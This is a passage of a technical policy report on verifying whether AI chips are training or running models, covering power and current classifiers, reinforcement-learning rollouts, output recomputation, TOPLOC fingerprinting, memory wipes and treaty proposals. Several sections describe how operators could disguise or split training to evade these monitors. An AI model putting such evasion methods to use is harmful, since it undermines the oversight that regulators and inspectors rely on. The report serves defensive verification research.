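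In this dataset, "inference" means that a model processes texts of 512 tokens, in the same batch sizes as in training, without generating any text. The comparison is clean because the recordings for each model differ only in the task, but it leaves out decoding, which is nearly all of the work in a long written rollout.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When a disguise was missing from its training data, the classifier detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule based on detecting the optimizer step raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

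Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe on an H200 but included decoding and took a different approach. An operator declares what a chip will do, an inspector records the current while the chip does it, and a monitor later flags any current that looks different from the recording. This method needs no examples of training. The declared work consisted of decoding, prefill and idling.

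In 23.4 hours of recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows of every kind tested. In a continuous test, it found all 188 stretches of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the model had only 168 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the larger ones in the study by Gargiulo and Kulp.

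The method also depends on the quality of the inspector's original recording. With one incomplete recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would have noticed the problem. A corrupted recording is more dangerous, because the monitor can miss training without raising an alarm.

### A power meter for the whole building

Data centres contain thousands of chips, so one meter on the building's supply is easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to recognise training by looking for its rhythm in the total power draw.

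All the power traces behind their detection rates are simulated. In their model of training, which follows published research, power cycles about once per second and drops by about 30% while the chips exchange gradients. They built the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with measurements from a real data centre. They measured only how much hiding slows a single A100 and how much it reduces learning in a language model with 30 million parameters.

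A real training rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so a search for one fixed frequency would miss it. Their detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around much. The score of the best path is

V = (1/n) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

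Here n is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j, numbered in steps of 0.0625 Hz, and L is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the middle of the band. A path loses one point for every step it moves between frames. The detector reports training if V is above a threshold.

Kimpson and colleagues' test detected at least 96% of simulated training runs in which the operator wasn't hiding anything, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. Since a day has 288 of these windows, a facility that follows the rules would still set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole day. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

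The strongest disguise in the study hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used it within a day. In the experiment with the small model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. It isn't clear that this increase would be the same for a large model.

The detector responds to a rhythm that workloads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training workloads, including inference with a regular pattern of requests, and tested them on three classifiers more elaborate than this detector. Each classifier labelled every workload as training in at least 97% of traces. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that offline batch inference may have a training-like cycle. Rollout generation is a form of offline batch inference, so the detector might flag a generation pool as training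 after all. It would then misidentify the computation, which is inference, but correctly indicate that the chips are being used for training.

### No reinforcement learning in the test data

None of the four studies lists a reinforcement-learning run or rollout generation among its workloads, under any label.

| Study | Signal | What counts as inference | What counts as training |
|---|---|---|---|
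| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters | 264 runs of language models and 88 of other models | Ordinary training, fine-tuning and disguised versions |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one chip | Forward passes without decoding | Three kinds of fine-tuning and disguised versions |
| Kimpson | Current of one chip | Decoding and prefill with a very small model | Full fine-tuning, LoRA and disguised versions |
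| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | Simulated customer service | Simulated synchronous training |

We can therefore only predict how these classifiers would label a real reinforcement-learning run. Rollouts would most resemble the language-model runs of Rahman and Tajdari, which are labeled as inference. The method Kimpson tested would probably also pass a pool of chips used for generation, because the operator could truthfully declare that the chips generate tokens.

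Colocated systems are probably the easiest to detect, since the same chips alternate between generation and updates. In the agent-training run that Gao and colleagues timed, updates took about 84 seconds of an average step. Kimpson tested a monitor on stretches of hidden training that lasted between 5 and 240 seconds, and it found all of them. If that result holds for much larger models, an inspector who watched any chip in a run like Gao's for one full step should see it train.

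With separate pools, even the hardware that runs the updates may behave unlike anything in the studies' data. Every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp contained a complete optimizer step, and Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained one. In the GLM-5.2 run, the median training step took 263 seconds. If each training step included a single optimizer step, only about one in 53 five-second windows would contain it. In the other windows, the chips would be running forward and backward passes or waiting for rollouts. The backward passes should still look different from inference, but these studies don't measure how often a classifier would recognise them without an optimizer step in the window.

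A 263-second step also repeats at about 0.004 Hz, far below the 0.3 to 1.7 Hz range that the detector for data centres searches. The trainer may go through faster cycles within each step as it works through the batch, but the simulation doesn't show whether these would be regular enough to detect.

### A cluster of 72 chips

The run that Tan and colleagues described used 40 chips for generation and 32 for updates. A perfect classifier that examines each chip separately would label the 40 generation chips as inference and the 32 update chips as training. By that count, 56% of the cluster is doing inference, even though all 72 chips are working on one training run and none is serving a customer.

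A snapshot could make the share of training look even smaller. The update chips in this run were busy only about two thirds of the time, so at an average moment about 21 of the 72 chips, or 30% of the cluster, would be computing an update.

A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this. At the false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would wrongly label about one of the 40 generation chips as training at any time. That error brings the total closer to the truth about the cluster, so a better classifier, by correcting it, would make the total less accurate.

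How much this matters depends on the rule. Under a complete ban on training, the 32 update chips would be enough to expose the run, because reinforcement learning can't work without updates. Under a limit on the size of training runs, the inspector would count 32 chips instead of 72, so the run could break any limit between those two numbers undetected. In the largest configuration of Beam's reinforcement learning, the inspector would count 1,920 of about 10,500 chips.

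The problem is worse when rollout generation and training happen at different sites. An inspector visiting any of the volunteers who generated rollouts for *INTELLECT-2* would have found only inference, and one visiting the trainer's site would have found a training job much smaller than the full run.

### Classifying clusters and the traffic between pools

The obvious remedy is to classify the cluster as a whole. Heim and colleagues point out that traffic between machines indicates that they belong to the same workload, even if the workload itself is unknown. An inspector could group machines that exchange data and label the whole group as training if any machine in it computes updates, in which case all 72 chips would count as training.

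This rule would also label many machines that serve customers as training. Cursor's Composer servers, for example, mainly help people write code, but they would count as training because they exchange parameters and user data with a trainer. The inspector could narrow the rule to machines that receive new parameters more often than some limit, although any limit would be arbitrary. A limit of once an hour, for instance, would include the generation hardware in the GLM-5.2 run and exclude Composer, whose cycle takes about five hours.

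The pattern of traffic over a connection is better evidence than the connection's existence. A generation pool receives large, repeated bursts of parameters and sends back much smaller messages with finished rollouts. A chatbot server normally loads its parameters once, then exchanges small messages with people outside the data centre. A cloud company could detect this difference from the size, timing and direction of the traffic without reading its contents.

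The size of a refresh varies, since Miles can send only the bytes that have changed, and companies also copy parameters to many servers when they release a new model. An inspector would therefore have to look for a repeated exchange with hardware that computes updates. None of the four studies tested this. Rahman and Tajdari used at most a single machine with eight chips, and their counters didn't measure traffic between machines.

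Heim and colleagues also describe a method that needs no classification. A cloud company can calculate the total compute a customer had available, which is an upper limit for any single run. For the 72-chip cluster, the limit would include both pools. The method works well if a customer rents chips for one purpose, but it greatly overstates the training compute of a company that uses most of its chips to serve users. It also leaves out any chips the customer rents elsewhere.

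Another option is to add a category for generation whose output is used to update a model. A regulator could then count those chips towards a limit on training without treating every chatbot server as part of a training run. But the category depends on where the output goes, and an inspector can't tell that from a chip's current or temperature. The operator would have to declare it, as customers would under the scheme of Heim and colleagues. The inspector could compare the declaration with the traffic between pools and rerun a sample of recorded inputs to check which model produced the outputs.

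### Open telemetry and its three categories

The lack of data from real reinforcement-learning runs is easier to fix. One proposal is for publicly funded computing clusters to publish labeled telemetry from their AI workloads. These clusters could publish labels for large runs, whereas AI companies probably won't label theirs publicly and independent researchers can't afford runs that large. The clusters would start with the counters already built into the chips and later add power meters, electromagnetic sensors and network taps. The Swiss cluster Alps could go first, since it has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and public researchers use it to develop the open model Apertus.

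The proposal begins with three categories: training, which builds a model; inference, which runs one; and computation that isn't AI. Gargiulo and Kulp use the same three. A rollout runs a model to build it, so it fits training and inference equally well.

Either choice causes problems for a classifier trained on the data. If the archive labels all chips in a reinforcement-learning run as training, the classifier has to learn that some ordinary forward passes are training. It would then probably flag chatbots as training too, because their signals are so similar. If the archive labels each chip by what it computes, the classifier learns to label the generation pool as inference, and the 72-chip cluster again comes out as 56% inference.

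For each chip, the archive could record what the chip was computing, which job the work belonged to, and when new parameters arrived. Researchers could then test whether traffic between the pools identifies a reinforcement-learning run and how often it gives a false alarm. The clusters would have to run such jobs with separate pools and record network as well as chip telemetry, which is more work than publishing counters. Participation would be voluntary, so the data would come from operators with little reason to hide anything, and researchers would still need to create adversarial cases themselves.

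## Checking what generation hardware is used for

An inspector may know that a pool of chips is generating text and still not know whether the text goes to customers or into updates. The forward passes are the same in both cases, but the arrangement around them differs:

| | Generating rollouts | Serving users | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Change after every update or every few updates | Stay fixed until the next release | Cursor's Composer gets a new checkpoint about every five hours |
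| Answers per prompt | Usually 8 to 64 | Usually one | Some customers ask for several |
| Scoring | A program or judge scores each answer | Usually none | Some developers turn users' reactions into rewards |
| Destination | Update hardware | The customer | Developers can train on old logs |

Changing parameters are the most useful sign that hardware is generating answers for training. Reinforcement learning needs answers from a recent version of the model, and an inspector can test which version produced an answer. The number of answers per prompt is weaker evidence. An inspector could count repeated prompts in a log, but a customer may also want 16 attempts at one problem. Scoring is harder to observe because it often happens on other machines, and a network record shows where an answer went but not what the recipient did with it.

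The proposed checks therefore test whether a server is running the declared model, or limit what else the server could be doing. None can rule out that a developer will train on a fixed model's answers a year later.

### Output recomputation

In output recomputation, the operator declares a model, the software that runs it, and its settings. A recording device logs the inputs and outputs. The inspector reruns a random sample of the inputs on a trusted copy of the declared model and compares the results with the logged outputs. A match shows that the declared model produced those outputs and that nothing else in the server's memory affected them.

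*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind, designed to stop thieves from smuggling a model's parameters out of a data centre inside ordinary-looking answers. A server at the edge of the data centre logs every input and output, along with the model version, the code version and the random seed. A separate machine reruns a random subset, and a security team investigates large discrepancies. The same system could expose a server running an undeclared model.

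The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. A rerun with the same seed repeats the same draws, but it often gives a different answer because chips round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digits, and the order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although it always picked the most probable token.

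Their own method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small differences. The inspector feeds the whole recorded answer into the model, so one early mismatch doesn't derail the rest of the comparison. This also makes the check cheap, because a model often reads text three to five times as fast as it writes. For each possible token i at each position, the inspector calculates

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for the token, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice is) and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. The model should have picked the token with the highest z. If the record shows a different token, the inspector notes how far its z falls short.

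Suppose the inspector gets 5.36 for "cat", 5.35 for "dog" and 2.50 for "tax". If the recorded token is "dog", rounding could easily explain its 0.01 gap from "cat". If it is "tax", the gap is 2.86, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

A single token is weak evidence, so the method averages over many. Honest reruns matched the recorded token over 98% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues then tested models whose parameters they had compressed to 4 bits, which changes the outputs slightly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished the compressed models from the originals with an AUC (the chance that a random bad sample scores worse than a random good one) above 0.999. Detection was harder when the inspector had to accept more than one type of chip as honest, and a slight increase in temperature on a 30-billion-parameter model was then hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

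On that model, Rinberg and colleagues limited the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. A theft that would have taken about a day would then take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in its abstract but as 10⁻²% in its list of contributions. This hundredfold difference would matter a lot on a busy server.

An inspector doesn't have to rerun everything. If a share q of the answers comes from an undeclared model, and a rerun always exposes such an answer, then n random reruns find at least one with probability

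1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An inspector needs 300 reruns for a 95% chance of detection when q = 1%, and about 30,000 for the same chance when q = 0.01%. The formula holds only if the operator can't predict which answers the inspector will choose.

The inspector also needs a reliable record. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log is trustworthy and that data leaves only through the logged connection. A company defending itself against a thief can ensure both, but an inspector checking the company can't simply trust the company's log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a cluster's traffic and records it in a way both sides can trust. The design is schematic and doesn't address chips that an operator hides elsewhere.

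These experiments tested for wrong settings, bugs and theft, not for reinforcement learning. If an operator declared that a rollout pool was serving customers with a fixed model, the pool's outputs would stop matching those of the declared model once training had changed the model enough. If the operator declared every new checkpoint, the outputs would match, but the list of checkpoints would show that the model was in training.

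Nobody has measured how much a model must change before recomputation can detect it. A single update changes a model very little, probably much less than compression to 4 bits does. The changes add up over thousands of updates, so recomputation should detect a long training run far more easily than a single update.

### TOPLOC

In *INTELLECT-2*, the trainer had to check that the volunteers' rollouts came from the right checkpoint. It relied on a fingerprinting method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) describe in *TOPLOC*. The method has four steps:

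1. While the model writes, the volunteer's machine looks at the output of the final layers, a list of thousands of numbers per token, at intervals of 32 tokens.
2. It selects the 128 largest values, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones.
3. It encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes and sends this fingerprint with the rollout.
4. The trainer's validator runs the finished rollout through the expected checkpoint and compares the values.

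The comparison allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. In honest reruns on different chips and with different software, at most 28 differed. When Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did. In these tests, the method therefore accepted every honest rerun and flagged every run with a changed prompt or model.

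Jaghouar and colleagues report that making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, and that a validator can check a rollout up to 100 times faster than a volunteer can generate it. Before generating anything, each volunteer's machine also compared a checksum of the downloaded parameters with the trainer's to catch corrupted files.

Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates are much harder to detect than a change of model. Their tests don't show that the method can distinguish one checkpoint from the next. A trainer can tolerate this because a rollout from a slightly older checkpoint is usually still useful, but it is a bigger problem for an inspector who wants to know whether the parameters are changing at all.

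Another objection, from Karvonen and colleagues, is that a matching fingerprint shows that the declared model produces those internal values when it reads the text, but not that it wrote the text. *INTELLECT-2* also checked token probabilities and where each answer ended. Token-DiFR tests the choice of tokens directly, but the operator and the inspector must use the same seed.

An inspector could also use fingerprints as positive evidence of training. If a pool's outputs match a series of checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run, the pool is producing rollouts for that run. The developer would have to keep those checkpoints and give the inspector some way to run them.

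### Accounting for work and memory

Recomputation covers only the outputs that the inspector knows about. An inspector can also check whether the server had capacity for other work. The operator declares every request that the server handled, and the inspector reruns a sample to estimate how much chip time all the requests needed, then compares that total with the chip time the server could have delivered.

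A rack of 100 chips provides 2,400 chip-hours a day. If the declared requests account for 2,300 of them, at most about 4% of the capacity was available for other work. If they account for only 1,200, the chips may have been idle or generating rollouts the rest of the time, so an operator with quiet periods would need a way to prove that the chips were idle.

Chip time is a better measure here than FLOP. Generation uses so little of the hardware's FLOP capacity that most of it would look unexplained even if the operator were honest and the server fully occupied.

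Power meters could supply an independent total of the work done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that an inspector who only reads the power draw and checks the declared number format can set only a loose worst-case limit on hidden work. Rerunning declared work on trusted chips of the same model helps, because their energy per operation matches that of the monitored facility to within a few per cent. A tamper-proof counter inside each chip would measure the work directly, but Ansari says such counters still need research. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for wide deployment.

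Memory accounting relies on the fact that a server can't run an undeclared model without storing it. The inspector sends a seed, and the server must fill all its spare memory with data that is slow to compute from that seed. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recompute them. Correct, prompt answers show that the data is in memory, so nothing else can be stored there.

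A memory check has to be very precise to rule out a second model on the server. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of chip memory, and the 32-billion-parameter model in the ROLLART experiments takes up 61 gigabytes, or 0.3% of that. A check that accounted for 99% of the memory would still leave room for three copies. Even a sufficiently precise check doesn't show who uses the first model's answers.

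### Data-rate limits and memory wipes

An inspector can also restrict communication without examining its content, by fitting a simple device to a rack's cables that caps how much data enters and leaves. Serving text requires very little data. A company with chips equivalent to 3 million H100s that processes 480 trillion tokens a month, roughly Google's scale in late 2025, would have 30,000 racks at 100 H100 equivalents per rack. Each rack would handle 16 billion tokens a month, or about 6,000 a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 25 kilobytes a second.

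A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would allow ordinary text but not video. It would block most conventional training across racks. The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending them once would take 16 days. But limits on communication alone would probably slow reinforcement learning only a little, because generation needs little communication.

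Memory wipes are meant to strengthen the limit on incoming data. At regular intervals, the server erases everything, proves it by the method used in memory accounting, and reloads an approved model through a separate fast connection. Passing the check shows that the server has returned to the approved parameters and kept no earlier data. With a wipe every five minutes and a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, at most 30 megabytes of other data can enter the server between wipes, which is 0.05% of the size of the 61-gigabyte model.

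The targets below are plausible estimates of how strict these checks would have to be to slow reinforcement learning substantially. Meeting any one of them would probably be enough against current training methods, but developers could invent methods that need less communication.

| Check | Target | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for work or memory | Over 95% explained | Energy per operation known to within a few per cent, which is only one of the errors involved |
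| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | About 24 hours for one rack, with over 100 terabytes left unwiped |
| Output recomputation | Under 0.01% of output unexplained | Under 0.5%, by Rinberg and colleagues |

The 95% figure assumes a state might be able to hide about 5% of its chips from any inventory. Once the unexplained work on known chips falls below that level, reducing it further helps little. The best published result for recomputation is about fifty times too weak.

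The wipe time comes from an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design. Storage drives cause much of the difficulty, and wiping a rack without them might take less than an hour, which would still be far too slow. Memory accounting and output recomputation look more promising, and developers could probably get them working at short notice, but no published prototype meets any of the three targets.

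### Three proposals for international agreements

Two of the best-known proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI, and one draft agreement, handle generation in different ways.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors check compliance with rules on large training runs using traces left on the chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a snapshot of the parameters held in its memory and log a hash of it, a short code that identifies the snapshot. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. When inspectors found a snapshot, the developer would have to supply the transcript that explains it, and the inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check the transcript.

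Shavit doesn't say whether the compute for rollouts counts towards a limit. But the snapshots would expose generation hardware anyway, because a chip that produces rollouts holds a checkpoint from the middle of a training run. In a footnote, Shavit suggests using the same method to verify ordinary inference.

This makes a large reinforcement-learning run easier to find. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and does a run the size of Beam's, with 1,920 update chips and 8,576 inference chips, and every chip in the run has logged a snapshot. By the formula for random reruns above, inspectors would need to examine 119 chips for a 90% chance of finding an update chip. If snapshots from the inference chips also count as evidence, inspectors would need to examine only 21 chips for the same chance of finding evidence of the run.

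Checking the transcript is harder. Shavit wants developers to commit to their training data before a run starts, so that they can't invent a false history to fit a snapshot. In online reinforcement learning, the data doesn't exist until the model generates it, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the idea to that case.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a system to establish which models, data and code ran on large groups of chips, meaning thousands of chips over several months. The system isn't tied to a single definition of training, so states could use whatever rule they had agreed on to decide whether rollouts count. Inspectors have to verify that declared work is what the operator claims, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

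Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check what hardware is used for. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters combined with partial reruns of the computation. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Human sources could be particularly useful for generation hardware, since an engineer who maintains the rollout pool knows what it is for. The technical methods still need a lot of work, and Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around them until that work is done.

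*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) depends most on the line between training and inference. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

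Monitoring starts by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. A rollout would ordinarily count as part of training a new model, although the checkpoint that generates it already exists. As with SB 1047's limit on fine-tuning, how rollouts are classified could decide which rules apply. An RL stage that spends 3 × 10²³ FLOP on updates and trains on only one in ten of its rollouts would need approval if only the updates counted, but would be banned if generation counted too.

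Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then replace some inspections with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips once these exist. An on-site inspector can see which machines are connected to a trainer, which is hard to tell from a power reading.

| Proposal | Are rollouts training? | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Unclear, but snapshots would reveal them | Parameter snapshots and training transcripts |
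| Baker and colleagues | Depends on the rule that states adopt | Chip features, network taps, sensors and human sources |
| Scher and colleagues | Probably | Inspectors on site, later mechanisms on the chips |

### What the checks cost

Recomputation requires running the model on real inputs, including users' private conversations. The inspector's machine also needs the model's parameters and the company's inference software, which rivals would like to have. Shavit suggests using a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of the records. The records themselves then go into the cluster, which reports whether the check succeeded.

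Cryptography could in principle remove the need for such a cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the parameters. Ong and colleagues calculate that with one existing system, a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate. Operators would have to prove only a random sample of answers, but even a small sample would take a lot of computing time.

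When reruns don't match exactly, the more variation an inspector tolerates, the more output goes unexplained, while a strict limit produces false alarms about honest operators. Inference software can give identical results if the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same, but an operator who uses it loses some speed and some freedom to mix hardware.

A check for changing parameters also catches legitimate changes. At 100 kilobytes a second, a new version of a 61-gigabyte model would take a week to arrive, so inspectors would need a fast channel for approved models and a quick way to approve them. A company that releases a few models a year could manage this, but Cursor would need about 1,750 approvals a year for Composer. Inspectors could exempt products like Composer, but that would exempt a form of reinforcement learning.
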